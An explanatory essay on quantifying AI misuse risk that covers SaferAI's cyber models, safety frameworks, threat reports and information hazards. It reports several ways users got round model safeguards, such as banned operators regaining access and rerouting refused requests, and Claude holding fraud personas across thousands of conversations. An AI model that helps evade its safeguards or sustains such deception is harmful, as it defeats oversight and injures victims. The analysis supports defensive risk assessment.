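Experts usually give a range for each probability, and an analyst who multiplied only their best guesses would lose that information. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value at random from each range, favouring the values the expert thought more likely, and multiplies the chosen values. One draw might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, which gives 0.9%. The next might be 0.45, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives 4.5%. After thousands of draws, the analyst can see how often the result was above, say, 5%, and which step's uncertainty affects the result most.

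Using the whole range also changes the central estimate. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If an expert thinks 100 attackers is the most likely number but considers anything from 50 to 450 possible, the average is 150. An analyst who used 100 would understate the expected harm by a third.

For each draw in its simulation, SaferAI takes all the values from the same expert, so that one person's consistently high or low estimates stay together. The simulation adds no evidence to the experts' estimates, so if all their ranges exclude the true values, its result will probably be wrong too.

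### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI has made the fullest public attempt to apply this arithmetic to AI misuse. Its method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into actors, attempts, steps and harm.
3. Estimate each factor without AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do.
5. Estimate how each factor would change at different levels of those indicators.
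6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

For cyberattacks, the researchers cut the 560 combinations of actor, target and method to nine scenarios. They favoured common attacks, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a real difference.

The indicators were scores on two benchmarks, chosen from more than twenty. One was Cybench, the set of hacking challenges from SaferAI's pilot, and the other was BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asked experts what a threat actor could do with a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. With these answers, they can estimate the risk from a new model using its scores, without questioning the experts again.

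*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares the risk without AI to the risk if attackers had full use of the best models of October 2025. It classifies attackers by RAND's levels, which run from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states).

| Scenario | Actor level | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Higher (the largest increase) |
| Data theft using bought passwords | OC2 | Higher |
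| Stealing and selling access to networks | OC2 | Higher |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | OC3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Lower |

AI added risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers had left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, so this proportion does not apply to cyberattacks in general.

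SaferAI estimated each factor's share of the increases by comparing the logarithms of the changes. In the invented example above, the chance of success is multiplied by 4.05 and the number of actors doubles, so the chance of success would account for about two thirds of the increase and the number of actors for one third. The factor with the largest share varied between SaferAI's scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. In SaferAI's models, AI also did not generally help weak attackers more than strong ones.

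Paired scenarios tested whether AI would let attackers move on to larger victims. The ransomware scenarios showed no clear sign of this, since the estimated number of attackers rose for small companies and hardly changed for large ones. In the infrastructure scenarios, AI attracted more attackers to large sites but increased successful attacks more at small ones.

The two falls in risk look odd, since an attacker who finds AI unhelpful can stop using it. The estimates for all but one scenario came from simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Where the baseline range had a long upper tail, replacing it with a narrow range lowered the average even if the most likely value stayed the same. The method may therefore partly explain the falls,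 and it could also have made some of the increases too small.

The largest increase rests on weak evidence too. Phishing depends on deceiving people, and neither benchmark measures that. Cybench has also become much less useful. The best model solved 55% of its tasks when SaferAI ran its simulations, but by July 2026 *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* put the top score at about 93% and rejected the benchmark because it was too easy to distinguish between new models' abilities.

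SaferAI's models hold defences constant as AI improves and assume that safeguards stop nobody. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an actor gets past the safeguards. That factor should multiply only the risk AI adds, because an actor who fails to get past them can still attack without AI. In the invented example with 100 actors, if one attempt in five got the model's help, the expected number of successes would be about 0.32 a year, compared with 0.2 without AI and 0.81 with full access.

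The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, but they consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. Even these comparisons need care, because the narrow ranges distorted some scenarios more than others and could have changed their ranking.

### Steps that depend on one another

The formula for required steps multiplies probabilities that are each conditional on success at the steps before. It therefore does not treat the steps as independent, though critics often object that it does. Those conditional probabilities are hard to estimate.

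The error can be large. Suppose half the actors are skilled, with chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.19 at the three steps, and half are unskilled, with chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. The average chances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, as before, and multiplying them gives 2%. But skilled actors succeed about 12% of the time and unskilled ones almost never, so the true average is about 6%. Most of the people who reach the third step are skilled, and their chance there is 0.19, well above the overall average of 0.1.

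SaferAI asks experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. This works if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones and the experts picture the kind of attacker who would have got that far. Defining the actor narrowly also helps, because attackers vary less in a scenario that covers only skilled criminals.

The four main factors can also depend on one another. If AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, more people will probably attempt one, but Murray and colleagues do not model that link. Jackson and colleagues describe the assumption of independence as "rarely justified" and point out that the number of possible links grows quickly. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

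Some of these links can be represented in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which factors influence which, with a table of probabilities for each factor. An analyst could add "attacker's skill" to the diagram and connect it to every step it affects. SaferAI uses a simple network of this kind, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes networks for setting limits on cyber risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, that approach can include defences as well as attacks, but a standard network cannot represent a loop, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. The tables also grow fast. A yes-or-no factor with three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these numbers, so a more realistic network may just contain more guesses.

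### Missing routes and extreme outcomes

The 10% ceiling in the invented example holds only if there is no way round the third step. If the attacker has an independent second route with a 3% chance of success, the total without AI is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%, more than twice the original 2%. Risk modellers often add a "leak" term to allow for unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they have probably not included every route. Any missing routes make their totals lower than they should be, by an unknown amount.

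Multiplying a baseline by an uplift factor doesn't work for new kinds of attack. If nobody attempts an attack today, its baseline is zero, and the result is zero however large the uplift. The analyst has to estimate directly how many people would start attempting it.

Averages can also conceal extreme outcomes. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost £10,000 and the other costs £10 million. The average is about £110,000, eleven times the typical loss. An expert who thinks of familiar cases will give an estimate much closer to £10,000. Murray and colleagues think their own method probably underestimates risk where losses follow this pattern, and recommend modelling the extremes separately. Decision-makers may also want the probability that losses exceed some amount. A certain loss of £1 million and a 1% chance of losing £100 million have the same expected harm, but few governments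 would treat them alike.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A further objection is that an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. If each stage is given a seemingly generous 80% chance, ten stages have an overall chance of 11%, and twenty have 1%.

Yudkowsky identifies three errors that make estimates too low when forecasters multiply the probabilities of successive stages, including leaving out alternative routes and failing to update on success at earlier stages. Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the nomination by assigning each of six stages a 50% chance. After Trump had passed four of them, that reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who has passed four such stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Yudkowsky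 adds that forecasters find it hard to allow for this in advance, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than experiencing one.

The remaining error is a preference for middling probabilities. If a step with a 50% chance is split into three equally likely parts, each part must have a chance of about 79%. An expert who says 60% for each because it feels safer reduces the total to 22% without any new evidence. Warnings about overconfidence can make this worse, because they discourage people from giving the high probabilities that many small steps require. Yudkowsky also notes that a sceptic has a motive to list more steps. A developer who wants to show that its model is safe has the same motive.

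Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance of reviving a frozen person was Yudkowsky's worst example, defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages going well, and he agrees that this is hard to do. He also admits that his first version, which he later corrected, had so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone came to a 75% chance of failure. But businesses routinely estimate how many people will buy something by multiplying together the share of people who pass each stage, from seeing an advertisement to paying. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final share.

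Those businesses can usually measure each stage, but analysts of AI misuse seldom can. Guessing the overall probability directly is also biased, because people tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a sequence will succeed, as psychologists have found. Splitting an estimate into parts can also make it too high when the parts are alternative routes. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance that at least one works, so an analyst who wants to alarm people can raise the estimate by listing more routes.

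The fallacy is therefore a good reason to check a total against something else, such as an expert's direct estimate or a test of the whole attack. It matters less when comparing the risk with and without AI, because an error that divides both by three leaves their ratio unchanged. But experts who are reluctant to give probabilities above 90%, even for a very capable model, will understate the ratio too.

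### False precision and the case for numbers

A result such as 8.1% looks more exact than the guesses behind it. If each of the three original estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the 2% could be anything from 0.25% to 16%. Errors in different directions often partly cancel, so the extremes are unlikely, but a mistake that affects every estimate makes them more likely. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones.

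*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies much the same equation to cybercrime, starting from a baseline of $500 billion in harm a year. It estimates that to keep the added harm from a very capable model below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would allow. But the baseline has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that range alone could put the figure anywhere from about 0.75% to 7.5%. Many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and they call the percentages illustrative. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year deserves more confidence than the 1.5% because it holds across the whole range of baselines, though it still depends on the other assumptions.

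Supporters of quantification argue that explicit numbers show where people disagree. Two analysts might both call a risk "moderate", one because she thinks the first step is hard and the other because he thinks the third step is hard. If they write their estimates as 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, both totals are 2%, but the factors imply different safeguards, and the analysts can see what to argue about and what to test. This benefit doesn't depend on the numbers being accurate, which makes it the strongest argument for publishing uncertain ones. The factors must be published too, because a total alone would hide the disagreement just as the word "moderate" does. Even then, the factors reveal only disagreements within the chosen structure, and an expert who thinks the structure is wrong can't express that by changing a number.

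Numbers also make it easier to tell when a model is wrong. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses don't rise, someone should review it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise enough that security companies should notice. Such tests will be hard to interpret because AI models and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, and Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage past attacks did.

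Nuclear safety is the usual precedent. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Critics attacked its figures, but it found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such faults. This supports the claim that rough numbers can be useful, but a reactor's components are known, while misuse involves people who look for ways round safeguards.

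### Bands instead of probabilities

Analysts can also use broad bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses likelihood levels that each span a factor of ten, such as "1 in 100 to 1 in 10". Assessors choose a band for likelihood and another for severity, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The UK's National Risk Register similarly plots the likelihood of threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks against their impact.

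Bands are quicker to assign, and an assessor who is wrong by a factor of two will often still choose the right band. This makes them suitable for scanning a long list of dangers, but much less suitable for measuring what AI adds. In the invented example, the chance of success rises fourfold, from 2% to 8.1%, but both figures fall in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, so the rating stays the same. A rise from 9% to 11% would move the attack up a band.

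Bands also do not remove the need for judgement about small probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* gives everyday examples to help assessors choose a band. For the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, it suggests rolling a double six three times in a row, but the chance of that is 1 in 46,656, which belongs two bands lower.

A team can use bands to find the pathways that deserve attention and probabilities for the few where a decision depends on the size of the change. Sometimes the evidence will not support a useful number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reached that conclusion for biological weapons and used the risk equation to identify the missing evidence instead of guessing the factors' values.

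## Using a threat model for decisions and checking it against real misuse

Developers use threat models to decide what to test, which safeguards to build and whether to release a model. Most safety policies connect these decisions through capability thresholds. The developer promises to add safeguards or restrict the release if a model reaches a threshold.

### From threat model to safeguard

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict form of this promise. The developer first states the most risk it will accept. It then chooses one measurement of how dangerous the model is and another of how well the safeguards work. For each level of danger, the developer sets a level that the safeguards must reach, and uses its threat model to explain why safeguards at that level keep the remaining risk within the limit. If the safeguards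 can't reach the required level, development or release stops until they can.

For example, the gang of five fraudsters collects 20 payments a month without AI. Suppose the developer of the writing assistant will tolerate ten more. In tests the assistant persuades 30% of recipients, so the gang would reach 30 payments after 100 exchanges if it used the assistant for all of them. The safeguards therefore have to limit the gang to 100 exchanges a month. If the next version persuades 60%, the limit has to fall to 50. The limit must also cover the gang as a whole, because three accounts with 100 exchanges each would give it the 300 it had before.

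The threat model also determines which tests are worth running. The developer in this example needs to know how often the assistant persuades a wary pensioner. For biology, Anthropic wants evaluations that involve real people and closely match the threat scenario.

Listing the steps beside the safeguards shows where nothing stands in the way.

| Step in the letter fraud | Safeguard | Who controls it | Evidence that it works |
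|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing recipients | None | Nobody | None |
| Writing the letters | Refusing to write false bills | Developer | Testers playing the swindler fail to get a usable letter |
| Answering replies | A limit on exchanges across linked accounts | Developer | The system links test accounts that one person runs |
| Collecting the money | A hold on first payments to strangers | Bank | Bank records show how many fraudulent payments the hold stopped |

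GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists four kinds of measure that developers use directly: filtering the training data, further training after the initial training, monitoring, and controlling who gets access. It counts testing before release as a fifth because the results inform the other four. In the letter fraud, these measures could affect only the two middle steps.

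### One threshold at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat intelligence report on misuse its investigators had found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also explains how the company based its biology safeguards on its assumptions about threat actors.

Anthropic distinguished novices who might recreate a known biological weapon from sophisticated users doing dangerous research. Tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the threshold at which they could meaningfully help sophisticated users. The company therefore aimed its safeguards mostly at novices. It used a classifier, a program that screens conversations, to block information that would let a novice recreate known weapons that could be catastrophic.

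Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about newer models, for which the evidence is less certain. It released recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, with stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of "dual-use" biology questions, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. A novice asking about a known weapon is fairly easy to tell from a working scientist, but an expert's dangerous questions look much like ordinary research, so safeguards that block them also block honest researchers.

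The public account gives the least detail on how much risk remains with the safeguards running. Anthropic says its classifiers robustly guard the areas they were designed for and cites two cases where they blocked dangerous work. Two successes are weak evidence of a low failure rate, because investigators may never notice the requests that the classifiers missed.

### What official guidance asks for

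The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance of January 2025 describes a similar process. Before training a model, a developer writes "threat profiles", each naming the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of each profile, plans safeguards, and records which tests it used for each profile.

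Much of the advice concerns the gap between testers and attackers. Developers should compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the threat actor. If the red team has less, developers can compensate by giving it more access to the model or dividing its task into smaller pieces. A substitute task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm, so that failure at the substitute suggests failure at the real task too.

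The guidance also recommends a margin of safety, which should be larger for severe or uncertain risks. In the letter example, a developer unsure of the 30% persuasion rate might allow the gang 70 exchanges instead of 100. The gang would then stay within the limit even if the true rate were about 43%. If the developer can't manage the risk adequately, the guidance suggests changing or delaying the release.

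NIST does not appear to have finalised this guidance. In early December 2026 NIST's list of updates showed the second draft and no final version. The AI Safety Institute itself became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A separate draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appeared in November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

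The NIST guidance is voluntary, while European and Californian rules have more force. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must cover models they use only internally. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. These fines may encourage developers to promise little in their frameworks to reduce their legal risk.

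The Frontier Model Forum's reports of 2025 and 2026 describe what its members do and are not binding. The 2026 report on cyber risk is more useful for decisions because it identifies the steps where companies think AI would help an attacker most, which are the steps a team should test first.

### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

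| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a developer would score if it copied the best answer any of the twelve gave on each criterion. This score is 54% overall, three times the median, so developers could improve a great deal by adopting commitments their competitors have already made. It is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, perhaps because some of the methods do not exist yet.

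To score well on risk identification, a framework must classify known risks, describe a search for unknown ones and model how each could lead to harm. Most developers scored near zero on the search for unknown risks. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it set thresholds using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can check whether a safeguard is strong enough.

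These grades measure what the documents promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may model threats carefully and publish little about it. Another may promise a process it doesn't follow. The graders looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and they used judgement in scoring. Their criteria came from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Campos was one of the graders. A developer that rejects that proposal could reasonably reject some of the scores. But the graders published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a developer can dispute them one at a time.

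Stelling and colleagues concede that developers may be pragmatic in using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to keep their options open while the science is unsettled. But these phrases also make it hard to predict what a company will do or to show later that it broke a commitment.

A developer could also object that publishing a complete threat model would help attackers by showing them which steps matter and which safeguards to expect. The draft NIST guidance accepts part of this objection. It recommends sharing threat profiles with other companies and the public, except where they contain classified or highly sensitive information, and describing safeguards without giving so much detail that they stop being effective. The objection justifies withholding details of a pathway, but not leaving out who can stop a release or how much risk the company will accept. Several of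 the lowest scores concern matters like these. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit.

### Five biology cases

Observed misuse can contradict a threat model's claims about who will misuse a system and what will stop them. The draft NIST guidance recommends that developers compare past risk assessments with what happened after similar models were released. Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes five biology cases, allows a rough comparison of this kind.

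| Case | What the user wanted | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with a funding application for research that would alter a virus, intended for a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| 2 | Several weeks' help in planning experiments on a dangerous virus | Blocked the work on stronger models, leaving the user with the weakest ones |
| 3 | A complete funding application for virus research, which Claude Opus 5 drafted in about an hour | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
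| 4 | Software for designing compounds based on venoms, for a state-supported programme | Mostly allowed it |
| 5 | Redesigned toxins for a national programme, and progress reports that kept their identity vague | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Its classifier was built for novices trying to make a known weapon, but the users in all five cases were working scientists. In the last two cases, they were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The classifier let most of that work through by design. These cases led Anthropic to conclude that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in such research, and that the company should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

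The first two cases show how users responded to safeguards. In the first, the requests came through a platform that served dozens of researchers. Its operator regained access within days of Anthropic's ban and later sent refused requests to another company's model. A threat model that treats a ban as the end of an attempt will therefore overestimate its effect. In the second case, the researcher kept working with weaker models, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help with analysis and planning. In fault tree terms, the safeguard closed one branch below an OR gate, and the researcher took another, less useful one.

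### Cyberattacks, fraud and weapons

Anthropic's report also describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns against many victims. It says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. Anthropic's earlier analysis of 832 banned accounts had concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors, and the company updated its classifiers to look for the behaviour it had found. If these conclusions are right, schemes such as RAND's levels, which tie skill to headcount and budget, will describe some attackers badly. However, SaferAI's models predicted no general tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, and a few striking cases can't refute that.

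Security teams normally slow intruders down by learning to recognise their tools, as Hutchins and his co-authors described. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and to rebuild it automatically whenever they did. An analyst can therefore no longer assume that detection forces a capable attacker to spend weeks making new tools.

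Analysts who consider one conversation or one model at a time can miss misuse like the following dating fraud. An app studio based in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio hired real people for live video calls and used other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Each conversation on its own looked like ordinary role play, and Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Analysts would have learned little about this scheme by testing whether a model refuses an openly fraudulent request. The video calls were still a bottleneck because they needed real people, although the studio could pay to relieve it.

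Some cases fall outside the existing categories. After its previous report, in November 2025, Anthropic found people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, including a group in Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic responded sensibly by developing new evaluations for this kind of work and launching classifiers to detect it, but this came after the misuse. The near-zero scores that SaferAI gave for finding unknown risks suggest that most developers will keep learning of new categories after misuse has occurred.

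### What developers cannot see

A developer sees misuse only by its own users, and only when it is detected. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators find cases through detection tools, the company's enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful swindlers use the writing assistant, and its provider catches half of the careless ones and one in twenty of the careful ones. The provider's records will show 50 careless swindlers and 5 careful ones, and an analyst who assumed the records were representative would think careless swindlers were ten times as common as careful ones.

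The biology cases have a similar bias. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search finds state-linked scientists, so their prominence in the report is weak evidence that novices are not trying. Anthropic banned the users in the fourth and fifth cases for using Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule and might have gone unnoticed.

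Better safeguards can make the record of misuse less complete. When a platform sends refused requests to a competitor's model, Anthropic can no longer see the most dangerous ones. One group developing military targeting software also ran an AI model on its own network, where no provider could monitor it. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and it credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing the model's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. But it would also have found none if the people misusing those models were better at hiding it.

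The cases also cannot measure uplift as a trial does. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group of the same attackers working without Claude, so its investigators have to guess what those attackers would otherwise have managed. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and says they are its most notable and novel ones and are not typical.

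Reports from other organisations can correct some of this, because two companies that see different parts of an operation are less likely to make the same mistake about it. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published its own account of a method that the Russian group used against hotel guests. The biology cases lack this check because, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other private company has published evidence that people may have misused its platform to develop biological weapons.

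### Predictions and reasons to revise

Writing predictions down beforehand prevents a team from deciding after a case that its threat model allowed for it, which is easy to do in hindsight. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI may occur.

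Because these predictions concern how the first such attack may happen, years without one would be little evidence for or against them. When an attack does happen, it will test each prediction only once, and several may succeed or fail together because they rest on the same assumption. Predictions about smaller and more frequent events can be checked sooner. For example, a fraud analyst might have predicted in January 2026 that large dating scams would still need real people for video calls. The app studio's hired workers would have supported that prediction, while a scam run entirely on AI video would have been evidence against it.

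Some events should reopen a threat model whether or not anyone predicted them. The draft NIST guidance tells developers to update their assessments when they learn more about real misuse or when society becomes more or less vulnerable. A team can make this practical by writing beside each assumption the event that would undermine it:

- The swindler works alone: investigators find a gang using the assistant.
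- The assistant cannot hold a telephone conversation: someone releases a tool that lets it speak.
- Its refusals hold: a red team or a member of the public gets past them.
- No free model writes as well: a developer releases one that does.
- The bank delays first payments to strangers: the bank shortens the delay.

The team also needs a fixed date for review, because misuse that nobody detects will not set off any of these triggers.

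## Handling dangerous information during and after the exercise

A finished threat model lists the routes to a harm, the steps most likely to stop an attacker and the places where no safeguard exists. Defenders need this information, but attackers could use it too, so analysts have to decide what to write down, who may read it and what to publish.

### Three kinds of information hazard

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the types it describes matter most in threat modelling. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something especially useful to an attacker,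 even if it is already public.

In the letter fraud, a finished bill and a script for reassuring suspicious relatives would be a data hazard, while the bare suggestion of billing people for roof repairs would be an idea hazard. If a bank's published terms show that it does not delay payments below £200, naming this in a report as the weakest point in the pathway would be an attention hazard, because swindlers would no longer have to look for it.

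Bostrom argues that attackers have countless options and must search for the good ones, so defenders who concentrate on their own worst weaknesses do part of the attackers' search. An accurate threat model is therefore more hazardous than an inaccurate one, because correctly identifying the bottlenecks also reveals where an attacker most needs help.

"It's already on the internet" is only a partial defence of publishing something. It is a fair reply to worries about data hazards, because the baseline already includes whatever attackers can easily find. It doesn't address the worry that publishing will draw attackers' attention to the information. But attention hazards are hard to measure, and an analyst who tried to avoid them all could publish almost nothing about misuse. Bostrom catalogued information hazards without estimating how common or serious they are, and he thought the best response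 was often to ignore them.

Trying to suppress information can also backfire, because an attacker may infer from the attempt that the information is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### Secrecy against checking

Withholding details protects the public but stops outsiders from testing a developer's claims. Suppose a developer announces that its writing assistant cannot run a convincing scam, but keeps the test questions and prompts secret. Readers cannot tell whether the assistant lacks the ability or the testers gave up too early.

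The main argument for secrecy is that nobody can take back a published method. If the method helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, the harm outweighs the benefit of better peer review. Researchers may also have no choice about secrecy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a study of how AI helps with weapons development could inadvertently break national security laws or treaties, and governments often classify the relevant data, especially on states' use of AI.

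Those who favour openness point out that secrecy can also hide mistakes and dishonesty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites companies in other industries that supported safety claims with flawed or selective evidence. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people who rise in a secretive organisation learn to use secrets to advance themselves. Kantrowitz argued that openness works better even for building military strength, at least in peacetime. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues warned that organisations without protection from liability may also suppress information that would help everyone understand a risk.

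The reanalysis of the Active Site laboratory trial shows the value of checking participants' records, because the number of novices who had used the wrong pieces of DNA could not have been learned from the summary figures alone. But only a few people needed to see those records to make the correction, so the case supports sharing details with qualified reviewers more than publishing everything.

Much of the conflict between allowing scrutiny and withholding dangerous information disappears when each detail is considered separately. Critics especially need details such as the number of participants, the baseline and the margin of error, which rarely help an attacker. The hard cases are details that both critics and attackers would want, such as exactly how testers got past a safeguard.

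### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a checklist for developers who publish results from chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues drafted it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a developer's report can earn full, half or no credit on each. The table lists four areas in which developers are likely to have information to withhold.

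| Subject | What the developer should publish | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The type of actor, the kind of misuse and the AI ability that would enable it | Hazardous details of the pathway |
| Example question | At least one question with an answer, and whether it is typical of the test | Dangerous parts, if readers can still see how hard the task is |
| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and whether testers tried to get past them | Methods that would help attackers defeat them |
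| Elicitation | The prompting, tools and computing limits used to get the model's best performance | Sensitive details needed to show that the testers tried hard enough |

Developers should also report scores with their uncertainty, describe any people they compared the model with, and say what result would have changed their conclusion. In one of the standard's invented examples, the threat actor is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. In another, the evaluators registered a threshold of 60% in advance, and a score below it would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Readers can challenge the description of the group or the choice of threshold without learning anything about how to make a weapon.

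Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for withholding a sensitive detail if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and says so in its report. The independent party then supplies a statement for the report, called an attestation, about what it saw. For example, an institute might confirm that the testers' secret prompts were a serious attempt to get the model's best performance.

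This is a sensible compromise, but readers still cannot see the evidence and must trust the reviewer instead of the developer. They therefore need to know how competent and independent the reviewer is. STREAM also lets developers withhold proprietary methods, and a company may find it convenient to describe a commercial secret as a security risk. A developer can earn full marks for honestly describing a poor test, because the standard covers only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe.

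An earlier industry proposal, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), is more cautious. It divides information into what developers can publish, what they should share only with trusted experts and what they should keep private. It puts "fully specified threat models" in the middle tier, but would keep those for the most severe threats mostly private. A developer can follow both documents by publishing a short description of the actor and the feared misuse without the steps.

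The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Failed answers are of little use to attackers, and readers need the details to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. But when a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Readers, including attackers, may then learn to treat a short report as a sign of a dangerous model. Developers could reduce this problem by deciding what to publish before they see the results, although a newly discovered weakness would still justify an exception.

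### Rules for the exercise itself

Life scientists have long had to manage dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) adapts an assessment from this field to AI in biology. An institution identifies possible misuse, weighs the risks against the benefits, and reviews its decision repeatedly as the work proceeds. Threat modellers need the repeated reviews because they may find dangerous information while working on a question that seemed harmless.

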